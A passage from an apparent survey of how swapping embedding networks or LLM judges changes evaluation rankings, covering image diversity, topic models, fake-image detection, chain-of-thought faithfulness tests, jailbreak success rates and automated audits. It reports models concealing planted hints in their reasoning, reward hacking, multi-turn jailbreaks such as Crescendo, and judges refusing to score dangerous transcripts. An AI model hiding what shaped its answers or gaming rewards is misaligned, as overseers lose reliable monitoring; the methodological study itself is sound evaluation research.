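The choice of network can easily change which generator scores as more diverse. Suppose generator A draws one image of a red apple and one of a green apple, both on the same table, and generator B draws two images of red apples in different places. A network that responds mainly to colour might give a cosine of 0.6 between A's images and 0.9 between B's, which makes A more diverse. A network that responds mainly to backgrounds might give 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B.

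Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) tested this on five image generators in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*. Their prompts cover 86 concept-attribute pairs, such as apples and colour. For each prompt, they took 20 images from each generator, sorted them into sets of eight, and scored the same sets with several embedding networks. They then used a statistical test on the scores, grouped by concept, to determine whether one generator was more diverse than another. The table shows three of the results, where ">" marks a significant difference and "=" marks no significant difference. The PaliGemma model takes an image and a text together, so its embedding can depend on a question about the image.

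| Embedding | Order of the generators |
|---|---|
| Inception | Imagen 3 > Flux 1.1 = DALL-E 3 > Muse 2.2 = Imagen 2.5 |
| PaliGemma, asked about the attribute | Imagen 3 = Flux 1.1 = DALL-E 3 > Muse 2.2 > Imagen 2.5 |
| PaliGemma, asked about the object and the attribute | Imagen 3 > Flux 1.1 = DALL-E 3 > Muse 2.2 > Imagen 2.5 |

All three embeddings place Imagen 3, Flux 1.1 and DALL-E 3 above Muse 2.2 and Imagen 2.5. Only the differences within each group depend on the embedding. Albuquerque and colleagues conclude that the embeddings "did not flip conclusions".

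In their additional results, however, Imagen 3 scores significantly worse than at least one other generator when the embedding is a vision transformer trained on ImageNet (ViT). That generator must be Flux 1.1 or DALL-E 3, because no embedding put any of the top three significantly behind Muse 2.2 or Imagen 2.5. Under Inception, Imagen 3 is significantly better than both Flux 1.1 and DALL-E 3, so at least one pair in the top three changes places, with a significant difference in each direction. The evidence supports the claim that the top three are at least as diverse as the other two generators, but whether Imagen 3 is the most diverse depends on the embedding.

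The broad ranking of generators is probably so stable because it averages over many concepts. On individual comparisons between two sets of images, the scores agreed with human raters only about 65% of the time, rising to about 80% when the raters saw a large difference. Averaging over 86 concepts can reduce these errors, as long as they do not consistently favour one generator.

The experiments with PaliGemma also show how hard it is to control what an embedding measures. Questions about the relevant attribute, which Albuquerque and colleagues expected to work best, had no consistent benefit over an unrelated question, "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" This suggests that the text had little influence on the embedding. No single network was best on every dataset. The ImageNet vision transformer was the most accurate on test sets built so that either the attribute or the object varied, but it lost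 that advantage on the generators' own images.

### Thresholds and topic trees

Text measures often turn a cosine into a yes or no, which complicates re-scoring. *TaxCE* (Mukku, Nanda and Pyati, 2026) presents a method that sorts customer reviews and complaints into a tree of topics, and three embedding-based measures of such a tree's quality. *Exhaustivity* is the percentage of text segments whose cosine with at least one topic reaches a threshold. *Granularity* is the average cosine between each segment and its closest topic, and *exclusivity* is higher when the topics have low cosines with each other. The last two measures are on a scale up to 100.

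Networks differ in the typical size of their cosines, so a threshold that suits one can be far too strict for another. Suppose three segments have best cosines of 0.70, 0.66 and 0.50 under one network and 0.62, 0.59 and 0.45 under another. The order is the same, but a threshold of 0.65 marks two segments as covered under the first network and none under the second. Lowering the second network's threshold to 0.58 marks the same two segments as covered under both. Without that correction, a researcher might mistake a difference in scale for a disagreement about the texts.

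Mukku and colleagues chose their original threshold, 0.65, by comparing the measure with manual judgements of 200 segments per dataset. When they re-scored product reviews with six embedding networks, they recalibrated the threshold for each one, with values ranging from 0.58 for OpenAI's larger embedding model to 0.68 for MPNet. The exhaustivity of their own method still ranged from 75.8 to 81.5. Recalibration makes the comparison fairer, but it also ties every network to the same kind of human judgement, so any agreement among the six is not independent.

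Searches for copied images depend on thresholds in the same way. To remove duplicates from their collection, Chandrasegaran and colleagues used SSCD, a network designed for copy detection, and chose cut-offs after inspecting pairs of images by hand. Pairs with a similarity above 0.90 often shared much of their content, but some were distinct photographs, even between 0.95 and 0.9625. They therefore treated an isolated pair as duplicates only above 0.9625. This cut-off is specific to SSCD, and two different photographs of the same kind of scene might have that similarity under CLIP.

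Mukku and colleagues report that three methods ranked in the same order with all six recalibrated networks. TaxCE came first, followed by a simpler combination of clustering and a language model, and then BERTopic, an established topic-modelling tool. Scores from any two networks correlated at between 0.89 and 0.97. On exhaustivity, the three methods scored 78.3, 58.4 and 44.6 with the default network, and switching from it to another network moved TaxCE's score by at most 3.2 points. If the other methods' scores moved by similar amounts, the gaps were too wide for the order to change.

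The exclusivity results are less clear. With the default network, BERTopic scores 81.3 and the clustering method 74.1, so the reported order cannot hold for each of the three measures. TaxCE leads BERTopic by only 4.4 points, less than the 4.9-point range of TaxCE's scores across the six networks. Mukku and colleagues publish per-network scores only for TaxCE, so readers cannot check whether TaxCE stays ahead of BERTopic when the network changes.

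When researchers test the robustness of their own method, they tend to find that its results hold, even if they act in good faith. They choose which networks to try and which comparisons to publish, and they would probably change the paper before publication if a check overturned the main result. A newly proposed method also tends to start with a wide lead. TaxCE, for example, revises its topics until they reach set levels on the same three measures, calculated on its own intermediate data, while the competing methods get no such revision. In a more demanding check, researchers with no stake in the result would compare methods with similar scores.

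### Descriptions of research literature

*How Much Structure Do LLMs Need?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) includes a check that covers every method it compares. The study looked at descriptions of groups of related research papers, like those in surveys of a field. A language model wrote six sets of descriptions, each from different material, and human authors wrote a seventh. The main finding was that the model does better when an algorithm has already grouped the papers by the references they share.

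For 20 of their 100 surveys, they scored the same descriptions with two embedding networks, MPNet and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. *Coverage* is the average cosine similarity between each sentence in the literature and the closest part of the descriptions. The other two measures assign each paper to the description with the highest cosine similarity. *Cluster agreement* compares the resulting groups with the algorithm's, and *modularity* measures whether papers in the same group share many references. Because only the highest similarity matters, neither of these two measures needs a threshold, and a network that raises all similarities equally leaves every assignment unchanged. The table gives each procedure's place by average rank, first with MPNet and then with OpenAI's network.

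| Material for the descriptions | Coverage | Cluster agreement | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers, grouped | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 4 |
| Ten most connected papers per group | 3 → 2 | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 |
| Papers that the model selected from each group | 5 → 5 | 3 → 3 | 3 (tie) → 5 |
| Papers that the model selected, ungrouped | 4 → 3 | 5 → 4 | 3 (tie) → 1 |
| All papers, ungrouped | 7 → 7 | 4 → 5 | 5 → 3 |
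| Search query only | 6 → 6 | 7 → 7 | 6 → 7 |
| Human authors' descriptions | 2 → 4 | 6 → 6 | 7 → 6 |

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez conclude that the procedures rank in a similar order under both networks. This is right for cluster agreement, where the three procedures given grouped papers rank in the top three under both. On modularity, however, the leading procedure drops to fourth when the network changes, and one that was not given the groups ranks first. The small sample may partly explain this. The original leader still has the highest median modularity under both networks, and in the main results for all 100 surveys, the three procedures given the groups again have the best average ranks.

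The comparison with human authors also depends on the embedding. Under MPNet, the human descriptions had the best coverage in half of the 20 surveys, more than any procedure. Under OpenAI's network, they had the best coverage in only a quarter, and the procedure with all papers grouped did so most often, in 35%. A researcher who used only one of these networks could have reported either that people usually cover a literature best or that a language model does.

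### Detecting generated images, where the answer is known

The swaps so far show that networks disagree, but not which one is right. Researchers can check this when detecting AI-generated images, because they know which of their test images are real. In *AEROBLADE*, Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024) built a detector using autoencoders, components of many image generators that compress an image and then restore it. They found that an autoencoder restores generated images more accurately than real photographs. So their detector passes an image through several autoencoders, measures the distance between the original and each restored copy, and treats a small minimum distance as a sign that the image is artificial.

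The distance is LPIPS, whose backbone can be swapped. Ricker and colleagues tested 1,000 real photographs and 1,000 images from each of seven generators, all since superseded. The table shows results for four of them as *average precision*, which is 1 when the detector ranks every generated image as more likely to be fake than every real one, and about 0.5 when it guesses at random. The last row shows a competing detector by Ojha, Li and Lee, which uses a classifier trained on CLIP features.

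| Distance or detector | Stable Diffusion 1.1 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Kandinsky 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS with VGG | 0.959 | 0.957 | 0.991 | 0.996 |
| LPIPS with SqueezeNet | 0.848 | 0.847 | 0.950 | 0.976 |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 0.755 | 0.765 | 0.904 | 0.960 |
| DISTS, another similarity metric | 0.866 | 0.860 | 0.962 | 0.928 |
| Pixel-by-pixel difference | 0.534 | 0.571 | 0.792 | 0.882 |
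| Competing trained detector | 0.895 | 0.835 | 0.732 | 0.744 |

With VGG as the backbone, AEROBLADE beats the competing detector on all four generators. With AlexNet, it loses on the two older versions of Stable Diffusion, and with SqueezeNet it loses on the oldest. The conclusion about whether a method without training can compete could therefore depend on the backbone, which a paper that reported only "LPIPS" would leave out. The score on Stable Diffusion 1.1 rises to 0.979 when only the second of VGG's five layers is used and falls to 0.867 when only the fifth is used. Using the fifth layer alone, like using DISTS, also makes images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 easier to detect than those from Kandinsky 2.1, the reverse of the order under all three standard versions of LPIPS.

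Because the labels are known, these results show that VGG is the best of the three backbones for this task on these images. The result doesn't transfer to other uses of LPIPS. When Zhang and colleagues compared the backbones, without learned weights, against human choices, VGG came last by a small margin.

No labels show whether Inception or the ImageNet vision transformer ranks Imagen 3 correctly. Re-scoring shows that the ranking depends on the network, but choosing between the two requires outside evidence, such as human ratings of the same images. Agreement between the networks would not be enough either, since both could reward varied backgrounds when the question was about the colour of the apples.

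## Re-scoring the same answers with another judge

Researchers can test the effect of a judge model in the same way as that of an embedding, by keeping every answer and re-scoring it with a different judge. Some swaps changed almost nothing, while others reversed the ranking of the models being evaluated. In several of the best-known cases, the definition of what was being measured changed along with the judge model.

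### One set of reasoning traces, three classifiers

Many language models write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before they answer. Researchers hope to monitor this text for hidden influences on a model's behaviour. That works only if the text is *faithful*, meaning it reports what shaped the answer. In a common test, researchers plant a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, a classifier checks whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

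In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young ran three such classifiers on the same 10,276 reasoning traces, all from cases where a model had switched to the hinted answer. The traces came from a companion study, Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), which gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight models. The first classifier searches for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second, which Young calls the pipeline, runs the same search and then passes any trace without a match to three language models, which classify it by majority vote. The third is a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4, which assesses whether the hint was a reason for the answer.

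The pattern search counted 74.4% of the traces as faithful, the pipeline 82.6% and the Sonnet judge 69.7%. The rates for each model, in per cent, were as follows.

| Measured model | Pattern search | Pipeline (rank) | Sonnet judge (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5 | 98.9 (1st) | 68.3 (7th) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4 | 97.6 (2nd) | 89.9 (1st) |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 93.2 | 96.0 (3rd) | 75.3 (4th) |
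| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6 | 94.8 (4th) | 74.8 (5th) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.4 | 94.7 (5th) | 84.9 (2nd) |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 85.5 | 91.2 (6th) | 73.1 (6th) |
| OLMo-3-7B | 70.9 | 80.2 (7th) | 56.9 (10th) |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 67.6 | 75.1 (8th) | 62.8 (8th) |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5 | 71.9 (9th) | 81.0 (3rd) |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 37.5 | 67.4 (10th) | 60.9 (9th) |
| QwQ-32B | 55.1 | 66.5 (11th) | 56.3 (11th) |
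| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5 | 37.1 (12th) | 39.7 (12th) |

The Spearman correlation between the pipeline's ranking and the Sonnet judge's is 0.67. With only 12 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90, so the true agreement could be weak or strong. Two models account for most of the disagreement: Qwen3.5-27B falls six places and OLMo-3.1-32B rises six. Among the other ten, the correlation is 0.93. The model that the pipeline ranks as most faithful is only seventh under the Sonnet judge, so the choice of judge still matters to someone who wants the most faithful model.

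The disagreement also depends heavily on the kind of hint. A sycophancy hint attributes the answer to someone such as a professor, and a consistency hint tells the model that it gave this answer before. The other hints place the answer in data attached to the question, in the grading code, or in information obtained unethically. The last two columns of the table count the traces that only one of the two classifiers marked as faithful.

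| Hint | Pipeline | Sonnet judge | Cohen's kappa | Pipeline only | Sonnet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 | 883 | 2 |
| Consistency | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 | 267 | 52 |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 | 151 | 297 |
| Unethical information | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 | 432 | 141 |
| Grader | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 | 313 | 230 |

*Lie to Me* uses the Sonnet judge for its main results and reports that models acknowledge consistency and sycophancy hints least often. When the pipeline classifies the same answers, sycophancy hints are the ones models acknowledge most often. The choice of classifier therefore changes which influences models appear to hide. Even for grader hints, where the two acknowledgment rates differ by only 2.9 points, the classifiers disagree on 543 of 2,829 traces (19%).

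The lopsided sycophancy counts, 883 against 2, suggest that the pattern search and the Sonnet judge define faithfulness differently. Suppose a model writes that the professor suggested B, then works through the chemistry and says this also leads to B. The pattern search finds the mention and marks the trace as faithful. The Sonnet judge marks it as unfaithful, because the text presents the chemistry as the reason and the mention is only incidental. Young calls the two standards *mention* and *dependence*, and considers both defensible. A mention may be enough if a monitor only has to detect that a hint was present. But every model in this dataset changed its answer after seeing the hint, so a trace that credits independent analysis may misstate the reason for the change.

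The pipeline and the Sonnet judge apply different definitions, and the pipeline relies largely on a pattern search for words, so the study does not show what would happen if another language model answered the Sonnet judge's question. On sycophancy hints, the pattern search alone reportedly marked 96.8% of traces as faithful, which would leave almost nothing for the panel to decide. That figure may be unreliable. Young's pattern-search rates by hint type average about 82% over the whole dataset, but the reported overall rate is 74.4%, so at least one set of figures contains an error. The results do support Young's warning against comparing faithfulness rates across papers that use different classifiers.

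### Changing only the judge

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, come closer to testing the effect of the judge model alone. They planted cues about a user's preferences, such as political leanings, and checked whether the model being tested said in its reasoning that it had decided to tailor its answer to them. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in data returned by a tool, and it either stated the preference or implied it. Two judges from different companies, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, scored every transcript from 15 models using the same rubrics.

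GPT-5.6-Luna found more stated decisions than the other judge for all 15 models. The two judges' rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.846. On a second measure, the share of all cases in which the answer follows the cue without a stated decision, the correlation was 0.739. So some models changed rank even with fixed rubrics. Both correlations lie inside the confidence interval for Young's 0.67, so the two studies don't show that fixing the rubric makes rankings more stable.

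The main findings of Gema and colleagues held when another judge scored the same answers. Models state their decision more often when the cue is in the user's message than when a tool returns it, and more often when the cue is explicit than when it is implicit. These findings compare each model with itself under two conditions. If a judge misreads a certain model's style of reasoning, it probably does so in both conditions, so much of the error cancels, which doesn't happen when different models are ranked against each other.

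Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C²-Faith*, show how far error rates can differ between models that do the same task. They took 450 mathematical solutions in which people had approved every step, and used a language model to replace one step in each with a plausible but illogical version. Three judges then decided whether the altered step followed from the earlier ones and, as a control, whether the original step did. The last column applies the earlier formula for error rates to a hypothetical system that makes an illogical step 10% of the time.

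| Judge | Illogical steps flagged | Sound steps flagged | Rate reported for the hypothetical system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 18.5% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 36.1% |

The system would look about twice as error-prone with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the judge. But a judge's tendency to raise false alarms depends on the task. When the judges had to find the faulty step in a whole solution, GPT-4.1 wrongly reported an error in 54.9% of the sound solutions, DeepSeek-V3.1 in 49.3% and o4-mini in 40.4%. A judge's strictness on one task is therefore a poor guide to how it will shift the results of another.

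Judges also disagree more when what they are judging is open to interpretation. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six judges use the same prompt to classify requests as safe, unsafe or "dual-use". Every judge labelled fewer than 10% of requests about violence and similar harms as safe. For requests about regulated advice, such as finance, and automated decisions, the share labelled safe ranged from 12.7% with Gemma to 80.9% with Llama. Gemma labelled most of these requests dual-use, which is reasonable. When the judges assessed GPT-4o-mini's answers to this second group, Claude Haiku 4.5 stood out by labelling most of them unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. All the answers came from one model, so the study could not test whether switching judges would change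 a ranking of models.

At the other extreme, judges agree closely on properties they can read almost directly from the text. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) studies whether models keep reasoning after an instruction not to. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 labelled 572,645 outputs with the same five-way rubric and agreed on 96.92% of them, and both produced the same main ordering of results. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) re-graded nine models' stored answers to 22 cybersecurity tasks, replacing GPT-5.4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The two judges agreed on 99.6% of verdicts, no model's score moved by more than 0.22 points, and the rank correlation was 0.98.

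Even very small shifts can reorder models with similar scores. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a test of how well models recognise and respond to risks in physical settings, re-scored five models' answers with the prompts and criteria fixed. Replacing GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 5 left the ranking intact. With Gemini-3.7-Flash as the judge, no score moved by more than 1.5 points, but on one of the two parts of the test three models changed order:

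| Measured model | GPT-5 as judge | Gemini-3.7-Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1 (1st) | 55.5 (1st) |
| EmbodiSafety-4B | 52.2 (2nd) | 51.4 (4th) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51.5 (3rd) | 53.0 (2nd) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.3 (4th) | 51.6 (3rd) |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 37.3 (5th) | 38.1 (5th) |

The model that shares the benchmark's name drops from second to fourth under the other judge, so a claim that this small model beats two much better-known ones depends on the judge. As noted earlier, shifts of up to 1.5 points can reorder two models only if they score within 3 points of each other, and these three were within 1.9 points.

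Two benchmarks from outside safety research help to explain why rankings can be stable even when judges often disagree about single answers. On *ComplexIF* (2026), which tests whether models follow complicated instructions, three judges had a kappa of only 0.53 to 0.64 across 14 models, but most of the changes in rank involved models with close scores. Rankings can also be stable because one judge is stricter than another. On *ARE-bench* (2026), a test of research ability, DeepSeek and Qwen judges disagreed on about 715 of 9,874 verdicts, and in roughly 648 of those Qwen passed an answer that DeepSeek failed. A difference in strictness like this mostly shifts all the models' scores by a similar amount, so their order changes little.

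### Attack success rates

Changing the judge can reverse which of two models appears more resistant to a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results from Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion for their own attack on two Claude models. Under a rule-based judge, the attack succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, making Haiku the less resistant model. A more lenient standard alone cannot explain this, because Haiku's rate rose by 40 points while Sonnet's fell by 4. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that evaluators may differ in their definitions or in their errors, and these four percentages don't show how much each contributed to the reversal.

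Some judges give every model the same score, so their results cannot be used to rank models. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a comparison in which a string-matching judge gave the PAP-top5 attack a success rate of zero on every model, while a judge called BABYBLUE gave it a rate of up to 43% on GPT models.

*MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a platform for testing models with attacks that unfold over several turns. Its judge gives each response one of five labels: compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal or no usable response. To choose a judge, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 the same prompt and compared their labels on 190 turns. The two models agreed on 83.7% of the labels, but GPT-4o labelled 23 turns (12.1%) as full compliance and GPT-5.2 only 9 (4.7%). All 9 were among the 23 that GPT-4o labelled as full compliance.

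Changing the threshold for success can reverse a ranking, as it did with the earlier cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.8, and the MUSE results contain real examples. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as the judge and report results both with and without partial compliance. On one set of 100 goals, averaged over six target models, the attack Violent Durian achieved full compliance 27% of the time and Crescendo 25%. When partial compliance also counts, the rates are 36% and 77%. The ranking of target models can change too. Under Crescendo, Gemini 3 Flash looks safer than Qwen3-Omni on full compliance alone (27% against 34%), but less safe when partial compliance is included (83% against 79%). Wang and colleagues did not re-score these runs with GPT-4o. Since GPT-4o labels more borderline responses as full compliance, it would probably have raised Crescendo's full-compliance rate more than Violent Durian's.

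Multi-turn attacks produce many more of these borderline responses than direct requests do. On 1,175 responses to direct requests, the judge's full-compliance label agreed with WildGuard, a separately trained safety classifier, 98.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.65. On 290 responses from multi-turn attacks, agreement fell to 62.1% and kappa to 0.28. Counting partial compliance as harmful raised agreement to 77.9% and kappa to 0.53, which suggests that much of the disagreement was over whether partial compliance is harmful.

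The wording of the judge's prompt can matter as much as the choice of judge. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, used one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 12 versions of a judge prompt to score six models' responses to 400 harmful requests. Although all 12 versions used the same definition of harm, DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. The rankings of the safest and least safe models hardly changed, but those in the middle often did. GLM-5 looked less safe than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one prompt (13.8% against 10.1%) and safer under another (15.0% against 16.8%).

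Zhang's second experiment shows how easily researchers can mistake an effect of wording for a difference between judges. It gave different prompts to three judges, and GLM-5 reported the highest average rate. But GLM-5 had received only the third wording of each prompt, which also produced high rates with Claude Sonnet. Averaging Zhang's published rates over the six measured models allows a comparison on matching prompts:

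| Prompts | Judge in the second experiment | That judge's average rate | Claude Sonnet's rate on the same prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two wordings, checking each claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 7.8% |
| First two wordings, assessing the whole answer | MiniMax M2 | 8.6% | 11.6% |
| Third wording of every prompt | GLM-5 | 14.2% | 17.0% |

In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet appears to be the most lenient of the three judges. On matching prompts, it labels more responses as harmful than either of the other two. Zhang acknowledges that the design does not separate the two effects.

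Comparisons between attacks or conditions can hold even when judges differ widely. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of the ECSO guardrail, re-scored stored responses with GPT-5-mini in place of GPT-5-nano. Attack success was still higher in the study's "decoy" condition than in its text condition for all ten pairs of model and attack that had room to change. Further judges from three providers gave quite different absolute rates and disagreed about whether a reply counts as a success if it contains the runnable structure of an attack but leaves out the harmful part. Other comparisons are less stable. In one case from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), BoN had the highest measured success rate of any attack but the lowest after a correction for the judge's false alarms.

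### Automated behavioural audits

In Petri, a widely used tool for automated audits, an *auditor* model invents a scenario and plays the user and the software environment for the *target*, the model under study. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores how strongly the target showed a behaviour such as sycophancy. Re-running the whole audit with a different model would change the conversation as well as the score, so isolating the judge's effect requires re-scoring stored transcripts.

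In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) had three judges (GLM-5.2, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K3) score transcripts of coding tasks from 1 to 10. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which extends the idea behind kappa to several raters and graded scores. Alpha was between 0.63 and 0.75 for the three behaviours they studied, which they call moderate, but at most 0.15 for the realism of the scenarios. They attribute the low figure to the narrow range of the realism scores, most of which were high. If nearly every transcript deserves about an 8, a one-point disagreement between judges is as large as the real differences between transcripts. The judges may then agree that the scenarios are realistic, but a single judge's scores would be a poor guide to which of two scenarios is more realistic.

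Slater and colleagues average the three judges' scores in their main results. This makes the results less dependent on any one judge but doesn't show whether each judge's scores would support the same conclusions. Scores also depend on factors other than the judge. Giving the auditor transcripts from a related benchmark raised one target's average score for reward hacking, the use of unintended workarounds, from 1.7 to 6.1.

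A judge can also refuse to score. Slater and colleagues first chose Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge but replaced it because it often refused. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) used Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to rate how auditors behaved in Petri audits. Opus 5 declined 126 of 893 transcripts, mostly ones about weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol declined 9. The study averaged the two judges' scores, or used the single score when only one judge gave one.

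This can create score differences between topics that have nothing to do with the audits. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol always scored two points higher than Opus 5. A transcript that Sol scored 7 would get an average of 6 if both judges rated it, and 7 if Opus 5 declined. Audits on dangerous topics would then tend to score higher because Opus 5's lower scores were missing. Limiting the comparison to transcripts that both judges scored would remove this effect, but also many of the most dangerous topics.

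The main conclusion of *BLOOM-WILT* (2026) held when only the judge was changed. The paper proposes LogitTilt, a method for drawing out a target's unwanted behaviour, and tests it with Bloom, another auditing tool. In one test on encouragement of self-harm, Gemma 4 wrote the scenarios, and the share of transcripts showing the behaviour was 99.5% with Gemma 4 as the judge and 96.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Sonnet wrote the scenarios, the shares were 97.7% and 89.6%. Sonnet was the stricter judge in both cases, and the gap was larger when it also wrote the scenarios. The study then re-scored every method's stored transcripts with Sonnet, and methods that steer the target's output kept their advantage. Those transcripts had been selected using Gemma's scores, so their scores were likely to drop somewhat under any new judge.

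Two judges' agreement on the direction of an effect is weaker evidence when the check leaves out the comparison behind a paper's main finding. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examines emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow flaw, such as writing insecure code, leads to bad behaviour in unrelated areas. Two judges scored 100 responses from models trained on insecure or secure code. GPT-4.1-mini scored 81% of the responses either 0 or 10, the ends of the scale, compared with 39% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.60, and the average difference between insecure-code and secure-code models was 0.54 points with GPT-4.1-mini and 1.04 with Haiku. But the paper's main finding is about which individual models become misaligned. The 100 responses pool models that did with models that did not, so the judges could agree on the direction of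 the average difference and still classify individual models differently.

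## Comparing measuring models with human judgement

To find out which of two disagreeing measuring models is wrong, researchers ask people to judge the same items and count how often each model matches them. The results have contradicted some natural assumptions, including that a better network makes a better measuring model.

### Better classifiers can be worse judges of similarity

LPIPS borrows its backbones from image classification, and classifiers have improved greatly since AlexNet and VGG. In *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022) trained 722 networks on ImageNet and tested them on the human choices that Zhang and colleagues had collected for LPIPS. For each pair of distorted patches, the network picks the one at the smaller distance from the original, and its score is the share of raters who made the same choice.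 If four of five raters picked the left patch, the network scores 0.8 for picking left and 0.2 for picking right. The network's perceptual score is its average over all pairs, multiplied by 100.

Perceptual scores rose with classification accuracy up to a point and then fell. The best scores came from networks that classified only 20% to 40% of ImageNet images correctly. ResNet-18, with an accuracy of 52.0%, had a perceptual score of 68.5, while EfficientNet-B5, with an accuracy of 66.3%, scored 67.2. ResNet-6, which has only six layers, scored 69.1, compared with 68.9 for AlexNet. Past the peak, accuracy and perceptual score had a correlation of −0.84.

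Training length mattered as much as architecture. The table compares each network's score after full training with its best score at an earlier point.

| Network | Fully trained | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-6 | 69.1 | 69.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 68.2 | 69.7 |
| ResNet-200 | 67.6 | 69.5 |
| Vision transformer, base size | 67.6 | 68.7 |
| Vision transformer, large size | 67.9 | 68.4 |

ResNet-6 leads ResNet-200 by 1.5 points after full training, but the two score almost the same if training stops early. An untrained network with random weights already scores 64.3, so the 1.5-point gap is more than a quarter of what training can add. Kumar and colleagues didn't test whether such a gap would change the ranking of any measured models.

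The cause of the pattern remains unknown, though several explanations have been tested. Comparing images by overall features, instead of position by position, raised the scores but did not remove the pattern. Learning channel weights from human choices, as LPIPS does, narrowed the gap between ResNet-6 and ResNet-200 from 1.5 points to 0.8. Neither the choice of layer nor the networks' sensitivity to distortion explained the pattern.

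The people in this test compared small image patches that had been distorted, for example by blur, noise or compression. A network that is poor at ranking degrees of blur might still be good at recognising that two photographs show the same kind of scene. The result is therefore a reason not to replace a backbone just because a more accurate classifier exists, but it doesn't show that old networks are better for every kind of similarity.

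A network that always sided with the majority could beat the human score of 73.9, which Kumar and colleagues call an upper bound. That score measures how often people agree with one another. When four of five raters choose left, such a network scores 0.8, but two raters drawn at random from that split agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. In a simulation by Kumar and colleagues, the highest possible score was about 80.

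### Predicting which units people can understand

Interpretability researchers have used similarity metrics to replace people in a more complicated task. In experiments by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, participants had to judge which images activate a *unit* of a vision network, meaning a single neuron or a single channel averaged over all positions. They saw nine images that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then picked which of two new images activates it more. The share of correct answers is the unit's human interpretability score, and guessing gives 0.5.

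In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) gave this task to LPIPS. Their procedure finds each new image's closest match among the nine strongly activating images, then picks the new image with the closer match. They compared these picks with people's using the AUC (area under the curve), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The AUC reached 0.71 for units in two early layers of a ResNet-50. LPIPS matched people less well in later layers, which tend to respond to more abstract content, so Klindt and colleagues limited their main analysis of artificial networks to an early layer.

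For that analysis, they used a simpler measure, the *interpretability index*. It takes the $M=5$ images that activate a unit $u$ most and adds up their similarities to one another:

$$\mathrm{II}(u)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\mathrm{sim}(x_j,x_k)$$

A unit that responds only to red objects would get a high value, while one that responds to both cats and cars would get a low value. The same formula works for a *direction*, a weighted combination of many neurons. Klindt and colleagues found directions by clustering images by the activity they produce. These directions were more interpretable than single neurons.

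That conclusion also held in the automated version of the two-choice task, where directions outperformed single neurons whether similarity was measured by average colour, LPIPS distance or membership of the same labelled category. The advantage was largest for colour and smallest for categories. The result also held for recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys.

The human evidence for this conclusion is indirect. People had been tested only on single neurons, so no human data show that directions are easier to understand. The main analysis also used a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, while the networks in the human experiments were trained on ImageNet. Agreement between three metrics makes the finding more credible, but a human test of some directions would be stronger evidence.

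### The Machine Interpretability Score

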